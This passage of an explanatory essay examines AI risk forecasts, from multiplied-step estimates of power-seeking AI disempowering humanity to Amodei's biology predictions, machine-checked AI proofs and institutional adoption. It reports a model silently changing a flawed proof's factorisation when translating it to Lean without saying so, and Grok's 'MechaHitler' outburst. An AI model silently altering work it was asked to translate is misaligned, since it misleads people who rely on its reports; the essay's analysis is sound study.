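The calculation also requires an estimate of what the measure would achieve, which p(doom) doesn't provide. Another reader of the essay compared AI with climate change, where analysts can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions and measure policies against it. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so a world without safety work is hard to define. A forecaster can deal with this by giving a separate probability for each policy, but most published figures don't specify what governments and companies are assumed to do.

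### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters calculate the probability of catastrophe from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that all the earlier steps had happened. The table compares his estimates with those of two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Eli Lifland.

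| Step | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some important tasks | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| A system that won't seek power against human wishes is much harder to build than a flawed one that looks good enough to use | 15% | 40% | 75% |
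| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% | 5% | 30% |

Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's (30% against 0.4%), though they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one step. They differ most on the third step, whether safe systems are much harder to build, so anyone trying to narrow the gap would do well to start there. The totals alone would not have shown where the largest difference was.

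The numbers are also unstable. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. With his lowest and highest plausible inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to above 10% without publishing new numbers for the steps. Reviewers of the same report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The method helps people locate their disagreements but hasn't resolved them.

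In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates used Carlsmith's steps to survey 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them to assume that someone builds AGI and then estimate the probability of each remaining step. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely humanity is to be alone in the universe. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the products was 1.6%. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 1% and 25% it is 5%, while the ordinary mean is 13%.) Just over half of the products were below 3%, so Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below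 3%.

### How the same steps give 2%, 5% or 27%

A simpler case shows where such different answers come from. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. For each step, the right probability is either 0.9 or 0.3, and a forecaster finds the two equally likely. If her uncertainties about the steps are independent, she can list every outcome:

| Steps that deserve 0.9 | Chance of this | Product of the six steps |
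|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 in 64 | 18% |
| 4 | 15 in 64 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 in 64 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 15 in 64 | 0.66% |
| 1 | 6 in 64 | 0.22% |
| 0 | 1 in 64 | 0.07% |

The median product is 2.0%. The mean is 4.7%, which is also the product of the averages for the six steps (0.6⁶). The mean is more than twice the median because a few combinations give a very high risk and none can give a risk below zero.

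A forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the mean of the risks she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, a walker at a frozen pond might think there is a 90% chance that the ice is thick, which would give her a 0.1% chance of falling through, and a 10% chance that it is thin, which would give her a 60% chance. The median risk is 0.1%, but her overall chance of falling through is the mean, about 6%. The spread is still useful because it gives her a reason to test the ice before crossing. Bates likewise urges funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

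Now suppose the six uncertainties have a common cause, so that the right probability is either 0.9 for every step or 0.3 for every step. The mean is then (0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶)/2, or 27%, almost six times as high as when the uncertainties were independent, although the uncertainty about each single step is unchanged. The geometric mean is 2.0% in both cases, so reporting only that figure hides the difference.

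In principle, conditional probabilities account for this. If the first step happens, the forecaster should become more confident that she is in the world where every step has a 90% probability. Her probabilities for the six steps should therefore be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 27%. If she writes 60% each time, she has not updated on the earlier steps she is assuming. Carlsmith lists this failure to update among the possible biases in his method.

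titotal thinks Nate Silver probably made this mistake in 2015. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will help him in the later ones. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, though Silver himself later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low.

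Estimates of AI risk show the same kind of dependence, because people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others. In every row of the table above, Garfinkel's number is no higher than Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith's is no higher than Lifland's. Ten people, counting Carlsmith, gave a number for all six steps. Averaging their answers to each step and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6%.

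Bates's random selection breaks up these patterns by combining one person's optimism about a step with another person's pessimism about the next. He acknowledged that correlated answers are a serious weakness of the method but didn't think they invalidated it. His choice of average matters even more. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 products was about 9.7%, six times the 1.6% geometric mean he put in his summary. When he left out extreme answers at a reader's request, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

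The claim that the risk is probably below 3% has another problem. A respondent may give a step a 50% chance because she thinks it really depends on chance, or because she thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible and doesn't know which. Bates recorded the same answer in both cases. The spread of his results therefore mostly measures how much people disagree, and he can't turn it into a probability that the world is safe without assuming that their opinions are spread out in the same way as the possibilities.

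Someone could report either "1.6%" or "about 10%" from Bates's survey without making an arithmetic error. Readers of a published figure therefore need to know which average it is and how the forecaster treated common causes.

### When more steps mean a lower answer

The number of steps can also bias the result. Most people hesitate to call anything almost certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 95% can give at most 74% to a conclusion with six steps and 36% to one with twenty. An author who wants a low number can therefore get one by dividing the argument into more steps.

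A forecaster can also break the problem into steps towards survival. Suppose that humanity survives only if it completes six tasks, such as finding a way to make AI safe and getting every developer to use it. A forecaster who gives each task 60% will put survival at 4.7% and catastrophe at 95.3%. If she instead gave 60% to each of six steps towards catastrophe, she would put catastrophe at 4.7%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's framing may lead Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk in this way. Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

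Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his six-step argument with three steps, and then in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He got about 5% each time, but he had deliberately made the versions consistent, so the agreement isn't independent support. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound on the total risk, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this.

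Using fewer steps can also mislead, because some events need several things to go wrong and a person who estimates the total directly may overlook that. Reluctance to give extreme answers then pushes the estimate up. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. The same reluctance can therefore make a direct guess hundreds of times too high and a product of many steps much too low. Asking a forecaster for both estimates and comparing them is an easy check. In Bates's survey, people's direct estimates averaged 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from the steps.

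### Alternatives to a single probability

The simplest alternative is to publish a whole distribution, as Bates did. A policymaker can then see that a moderate average combines many low estimates with a few very high ones. But somebody has to choose the shape of the distribution, usually with little evidence.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) wants to separate randomness from ignorance. In one example, a die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

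For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which is everything the evidence hasn't ruled out. Lohn converts these to a probability with the formula C/(C + N).

An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might assign 0.25 to catastrophe (C), 0.75 to no catastrophe (N) and nothing to ignorance. She might also assign 0.001 to C, 0.003 to N and 0.996 to ignorance, since C is still a quarter of C + N. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is C plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. A minister who knew which she meant could tell whether more research would be likely to change the estimate.

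The method could also explain some disagreements. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief of only 0.05%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ over the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs.

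The conversion to a probability is less convincing. With 99.6% ignorance, Lohn's formula gives 25% from almost no evidence, while dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would give about 50%. The three numbers give no reason to prefer either method, but a government that wants to weigh costs against benefits still has to choose one.

Combining experts requires more choices. Lohn takes two who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and shows how three rules work:

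- Dempster's rule multiplies their assessments, discards the part where they contradict each other and scales up the rest.
- Yager's rule also multiplies them, but counts the contradictions as ignorance.
- Logarithmic pooling takes a kind of average, and suits experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

| What the analyst assumes about the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
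|---|---|---|---|
| They are ignorant about the other 85% and 80% | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain that the rest means no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, each 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, each 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

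The original 15% and 20% can therefore lead to a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Most of that range depends on what the experts meant, which an analyst can ask them, and the rest depends on the rule.

Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that each expert brings independent evidence. If ten experts each assign 15% to catastrophe and leave the other 85% unassigned, both rules give a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. That would be reasonable if the experts had made ten separate discoveries, but if they had all read the same book, the analyst would have counted it ten times. Experts on AI risk mostly know the same arguments, so logarithmic pooling is usually safer.

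Dempster's rule has another well-known problem when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one mechanic is 99% sure that a car has a dead battery, another is 99% sure that the starter motor has failed, and both give the remaining 1% to the fuel pump. The pump is the only cause they both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100% of the combined belief. Yager's rule assigns almost all of the belief to ignorance instead, which better describes what the car's owner has learned.

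Lohn acknowledges that these tools can produce strange results and that experts would still be guessing. Forecasters have had more practice with probabilities, which also have established scoring methods. He defends the tools mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk, and does not claim that they are more accurate.

His practical proposal doesn't depend on any of the combination rules. When policymakers ask an expert for a probability, he wants them also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This takes almost no extra effort, and the answers would show whether a low estimate comes from good reasons to feel safe or only from a lack of reasons to worry.

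The answers would not settle how a government should act when the evidence is weak on both sides. Lohn expects that so much ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same ignorance but oppose restrictions on AI development.

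## The evidence behind promises that AI will solve major problems

Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe to support the estimate with a reference class, a tested theory or a track record. Promises about AI also contain numerical forecasts, and the most detailed comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

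### How Amodei gets a century into a decade

Amodei's timeline begins with the arrival of "powerful AI". He thought this could happen as early as 2026, but he set the date aside and asked what would follow. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay, describes millions of copies of one model, each able to work alone for days or weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed, and to run laboratory equipment through a computer. This system would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people which ones to run.

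Amodei then borrows from economics the idea that the return on adding more of one input depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He applies this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

He thinks it would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in the field. He guesses that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the normal pace, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

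| Step | What Amodei offers in support |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | Assumption |
| A few discoveries drive most progress | His own estimate, with examples |
| More intelligence would speed them up | The same few scientists often make them, many came years later than they could have, and most don't depend on one another |
| The speed-up is at least tenfold | Judgement |
| It is probably well below a hundredfold in any one year | Judgement about how long experiments take and how many must wait for earlier results |
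| A new drug needs about a year from start to finish | Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months |
| Patients get the treatments | Medicine's good record of putting new drugs to use |

The historical evidence makes some speed-up plausible, but none of it shows a tenfold one. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. Some of those years went into experiments. Biologists showed only in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and even more capable researchers would have had to grow bacteria to show it. Amodei also notes that successful projects were often small and unpromising at first, but determining whether talent or luck made the difference would require counting similar projects that failed.

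The multiplication also assumes that the rest of progress speeds up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent while everything else continues at its old pace, total progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times the normal rate. That would give about 28 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei gets the full factor of ten because he believes the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries.

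### Slow cells and slow trials

Amodei acknowledges the main obstacles: experiments take time, good data are scarce, living things are complicated, and trials involve people and rules. He expects these to hold AI back at first but thinks it will find ways around many of them later.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply published by Asimov Press, McCarty accepts this list but gives the obstacles more weight. Human cells divide about once a day. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. One laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding the cause, a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket.

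The shortage of data may be harder to overcome. Biologists often can't tell whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. McCarty doubts that even a superintelligent system could do its best work without better measurements of how cells change over time.

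Amodei can answer that his system would invent the faster methods and better instruments McCarty wants. McCarty partly agrees, and calls it a chicken-and-egg problem. They differ mostly over how long the early, slow stage would last. Neither has data on this, though it could determine whether a century of progress takes ten years or thirty.

Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. He is partly right, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. But a larger effect doesn't make a slow disease develop faster. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly because enough unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus within months. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so a trial of a drug to prevent it could take many years however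 well the drug works. Amodei hopes that better animal models or simulations will replace some human testing. In a footnote, he concedes that AI could double the human lifespan within the period he forecasts and no one would yet be able to tell.

Other readers thought Amodei promised too little. Commenters on the forum LessWrong asked why AI would stop near the level of the best humans, and suggested that robots or nanotechnology could speed up experiments. One expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat top experts in 2027 and humanity went as fast as possible. At the other extreme, Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen with raising the concern that data and social factors might leave superhuman intelligence with little to add. Even when they start from the same imagined system, estimates of its effects range from almost no change to an unrecognisable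 world.

Nobody will be able to check the headline claim directly, because that would require knowing what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. Amodei's more concrete predictions, such as the elimination of most cancers, are easier to check. If the period starts when Nobel-level models arrive, which he expects between early 2027 and early 2028, the medical progress he predicts should be complete between 2032 and 2038. He gives no probability for it, and calls his predictions guesses made without a rigorous method. He is less confident about ending poverty, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy.

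### Three claims in one announcement

The first results that might support promises that AI will solve major problems came in 2026. A company that announces such a result may be claiming that AI helped, that AI made the discovery, or that the underlying human problem is solved.

Researchers can establish that AI helped by showing what they asked it and what it produced. To claim that AI made the discovery, they must also show which parts came from people and earlier papers. A discovery solves a human problem only if it achieves the purpose people wanted it for. A paper that identifies a promising molecule for treating cancer does not by itself help patients recover.

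Such claims are easiest to check in mathematics, because checking a proof requires no laboratory experiments or clinical trials. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether this can happen. Quanta Magazine's headline that day was *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

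AI did most of the work on OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, though people chose the problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem. Such rumours are useful because they suggest where an attempt might succeed.

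According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the AI's 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. They had hoped for new tools for understanding fluids, which might lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

OpenAI also supplied its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the final statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A person must still check that the statement is the one people care about.

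Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much checking is possible. He released it on 20 November, having worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
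- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. This is about as strong as verification gets in any science. The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* later said that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code proved the right statement, but the third check does that.

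A Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the translation, although the original proof was wrong.

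They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

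By late November the four largest claims had reached different stages:

| Claim | Outside checking | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown (OpenAI, September) | Mathematicians believe it is correct | A written proof that matches the Lean code and that people can learn from |
| Existence half of the Yang–Mills problem in physics (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which remains unpublished, and the other half of the problem |
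| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | A readable explanation |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | None reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. The physicist Edward Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He guessed that the other half of the problem, which might help explain how quarks bind together, was "pretty far off".

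None of these results can win a Clay prize soon. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and on 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The rules date from a time when people could check a proof only by following it, so acceptance implied that somebody understood it. Alpöge has a checked proof, but he admits that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He had chosen the approach and Claude supplied key steps, so AI made a large share of the discovery. But as the number theorist Frank Calegari put it, "Now the work on RH can begin." Mathematicians mostly believed the hypothesis already, and they wanted to know why it is true.

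Some forecasts also don't separate helping from discovering. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A "yes" wouldn't distinguish between the two. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecast is 4% a year. If the Riemann proof counts, the event came in the first of those years, and this is another case of experts expecting too little from AI on a well-defined task.

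### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems can't show how often AI succeeds. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

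At $2,000 per attempt, a model that solves half of the problems it tries would need about 20 attempts to get ten successes, for a total of $40,000. A model that solves only 3% would need about 330 attempts, or roughly $670,000. Both could produce the same list of ten results, and readers cannot tell from the announcement which kind of model OpenAI has.

Hindustan Times reports that AI laboratories have flooded mathematics with papers that people can barely follow. Even if every paper is correct, counting them measures only output, not the success rate. A 3% success rate would be valuable to a mathematician who can make hundreds of attempts, but a patient whose doctor has one chance to choose a treatment needs far better odds.

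OpenAI has taken part in a fairer test, First Proof, for which mathematicians chose ten research problems. OpenAI ran its model on all ten and published the model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a panel OpenAI set up to advise it on mathematics has since recommended that AI companies publish how they select their tasks.

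Credit to earlier work also needs checking, which Lean can't do. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. The theorems can still be true, but the use of earlier ideas weakens the claim that AI discovered them.

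### From a discovery to a cure

Hindustan Times points out that medicine has nothing comparable to Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. Software therefore can't certify a medical answer that nobody can explain. Credit is just as hard to settle. For example, a company might announce that its model has discovered a new enzyme, and a university group might reply that it had already studied the enzyme for years and published some of its findings.

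The model might still have helped, perhaps by noticing something in the published data that the researchers had missed, but the company could no longer claim that AI made the discovery alone. Other laboratories could test whether the enzyme works as described, but their results wouldn't show who had the idea. Someone would have to compare the group's earlier papers with the model's output to work out what each contributed.

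A new enzyme wouldn't cure anyone by itself either. CRISPR began as a discovery about bacteria, and turning it into treatments took years of laboratory work and trials. A mathematician can give a computer 17 million lines of code and have an answer the next day, but a biologist who proposes a drug has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover or relapse. The mathematical results therefore support Amodei's assumption that AI can do intellectual work at the highest level. They are much weaker evidence for his tenfold speed-up in medicine, because mathematicians don't face the delays that he and McCarty describe.

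## What the forecasts assume about institutions

Institutions must adopt or allow AI that can do office work before it changes anyone's life, just as a drug that works still needs a regulator to approve it, doctors to prescribe it and somebody to pay for it. Firms choose whether to buy the AI and how to rearrange work around it. Regulators can restrict it, and professional rules on liability and confidentiality limit what a doctor or lawyer may hand over to it. Governments can subsidise it, take control of it or ban it, and its developer can hold it back.

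Many forecasters leave institutions out on purpose. AI Impacts told its respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and the AI Futures Project dates its milestones assuming that nobody deliberately slows down much. Both choices are reasonable for dating a capability. But a forecast that AI will replace office workers by a certain year also needs an account of how organizations behave, and critics say that writers on AGI either lack one or have a bad one.

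### Four stages between a laboratory and an economy

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known alternative account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy much as electricity and the internet did, which they also call normal technologies, and they expect this to take decades. They separate four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
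|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | The difficulty of making a product reliable where errors are costly, and knowledge that organisations never wrote down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to learn what it is good for and change their habits |
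| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Changes to the structure of firms, to social norms and to laws |

In slides on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with it, and the last stage is extreme personalisation.

AI systems improve quickly when they can practise safely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but they needed more than two decades because they couldn't let the cars crash while learning.

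Medicine has the same problem. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could only learn how to do this by trying.

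Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two to turn into a reliable product, five for most firms to buy and twelve for them to reorganise around, for a total of 20 years. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls to 19.1 years. If it speeds up the first three stages that much, the total is still 12.8 years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that the pace of AI research matters much less than most forecasters suppose. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

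The thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their picture as the median outcome but give no probabilities, and they declined when the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe 2035 or 2045. They did make a few predictions that others can check, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which is evidence against that prediction, although a single tournament can't settle it. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26.

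### What a bureaucracy is for

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi begin *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) with what institutions do. They build on the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, who argued that human rationality is bounded because the world is far more complicated than any mind can grasp. Someone looking for a flat can't compare every flat in the city, so she "satisfices", Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

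Institutions help millions of people with limited minds act together by simplifying the world. A baker can learn from the price of wheat that it has become scarce without knowing about the drought, and a census reduces a country's households to a few categories that officials can use for planning. Farrell and Shalizi call such simplifications "coarse-grainings".

Every grading system discards information, often to somebody's advantage. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the market sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

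A language model is also a simplified representation of an enormous body of text. Developers train it to do well on average, which makes it worse in rare situations, and its output may not show when a situation is rare. An office that adopts AI therefore gains new abilities, but there are also new kinds of cases that it handles badly without noticing.

Farrell and Shalizi accuse writers on AGI of treating institutions as worthless and expecting intelligence to do away with them. In the accounts they criticise, a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's orders, staff distort those orders as they pass them down, and AI agents would follow them exactly. Their main example is a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who imagine a single vast AGI system completing all of a government's tasks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier also warn that such a state could be hard to understand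 and less free.

Farrell and Shalizi think such ideas have already influenced policy. Shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of cuts to the US government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026, and that the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. One conversation can't show what caused the cuts, and Farrell and Shalizi say there were many causes. But this person drew a conclusion about staffing directly from an AGI timeline, without addressing the steps in between.

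Their main objection is that many administrative decisions have no correct answer for a computer to find. During the Depression, the US agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A better model could have predicted the effects of each policy, but it could not have settled how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials at every level make such choices. They coordinate by adjusting to one another as well as by obeying orders.

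People would also try to manipulate the new system. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, so officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders ask AI for reports instead, their subordinates can write documents that lead it to flattering conclusions. Farrell and Shalizi don't know which side would gain.

They also expect AI to be useful. The US armed services use such different terms that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them, and a language model could translate between the services. It could also connect papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida.

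The argument about trade-offs works well against anyone who expects AI to make politics unnecessary. It is less useful for judging how much of an official's work AI could take over. Human officials also can't calculate the right trade-off and make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, and a government might choose a system that is slightly worse than its staff but much cheaper. Farrell and Shalizi don't compare AI systems with human officials, and they say they are not trying to predict the future. They offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear.

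### How AI might get around slow institutions

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that a general system removes many of the barriers to its own adoption. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions, hire specialists and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a treatment plan can type in a question. Alexander, a doctor, says that he and a growing number of his medical colleagues do this, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

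Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing a survey by the American Medical Association. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from differences in what the surveys counted as use.

Alexander and colleagues make a similar argument about self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that developers needed may only show how inefficiently today's AI learns. A system that learned as quickly as a teenager would shorten development. But a regulator would still want evidence that serious accidents are rare, and faster learning doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed to provide it. If human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive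 about 300 million miles without one before anyone can be 95% sure that it is no worse.

Competition could also force institutions to move faster. Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Their example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and went on a tirade that lasted hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions afterward.

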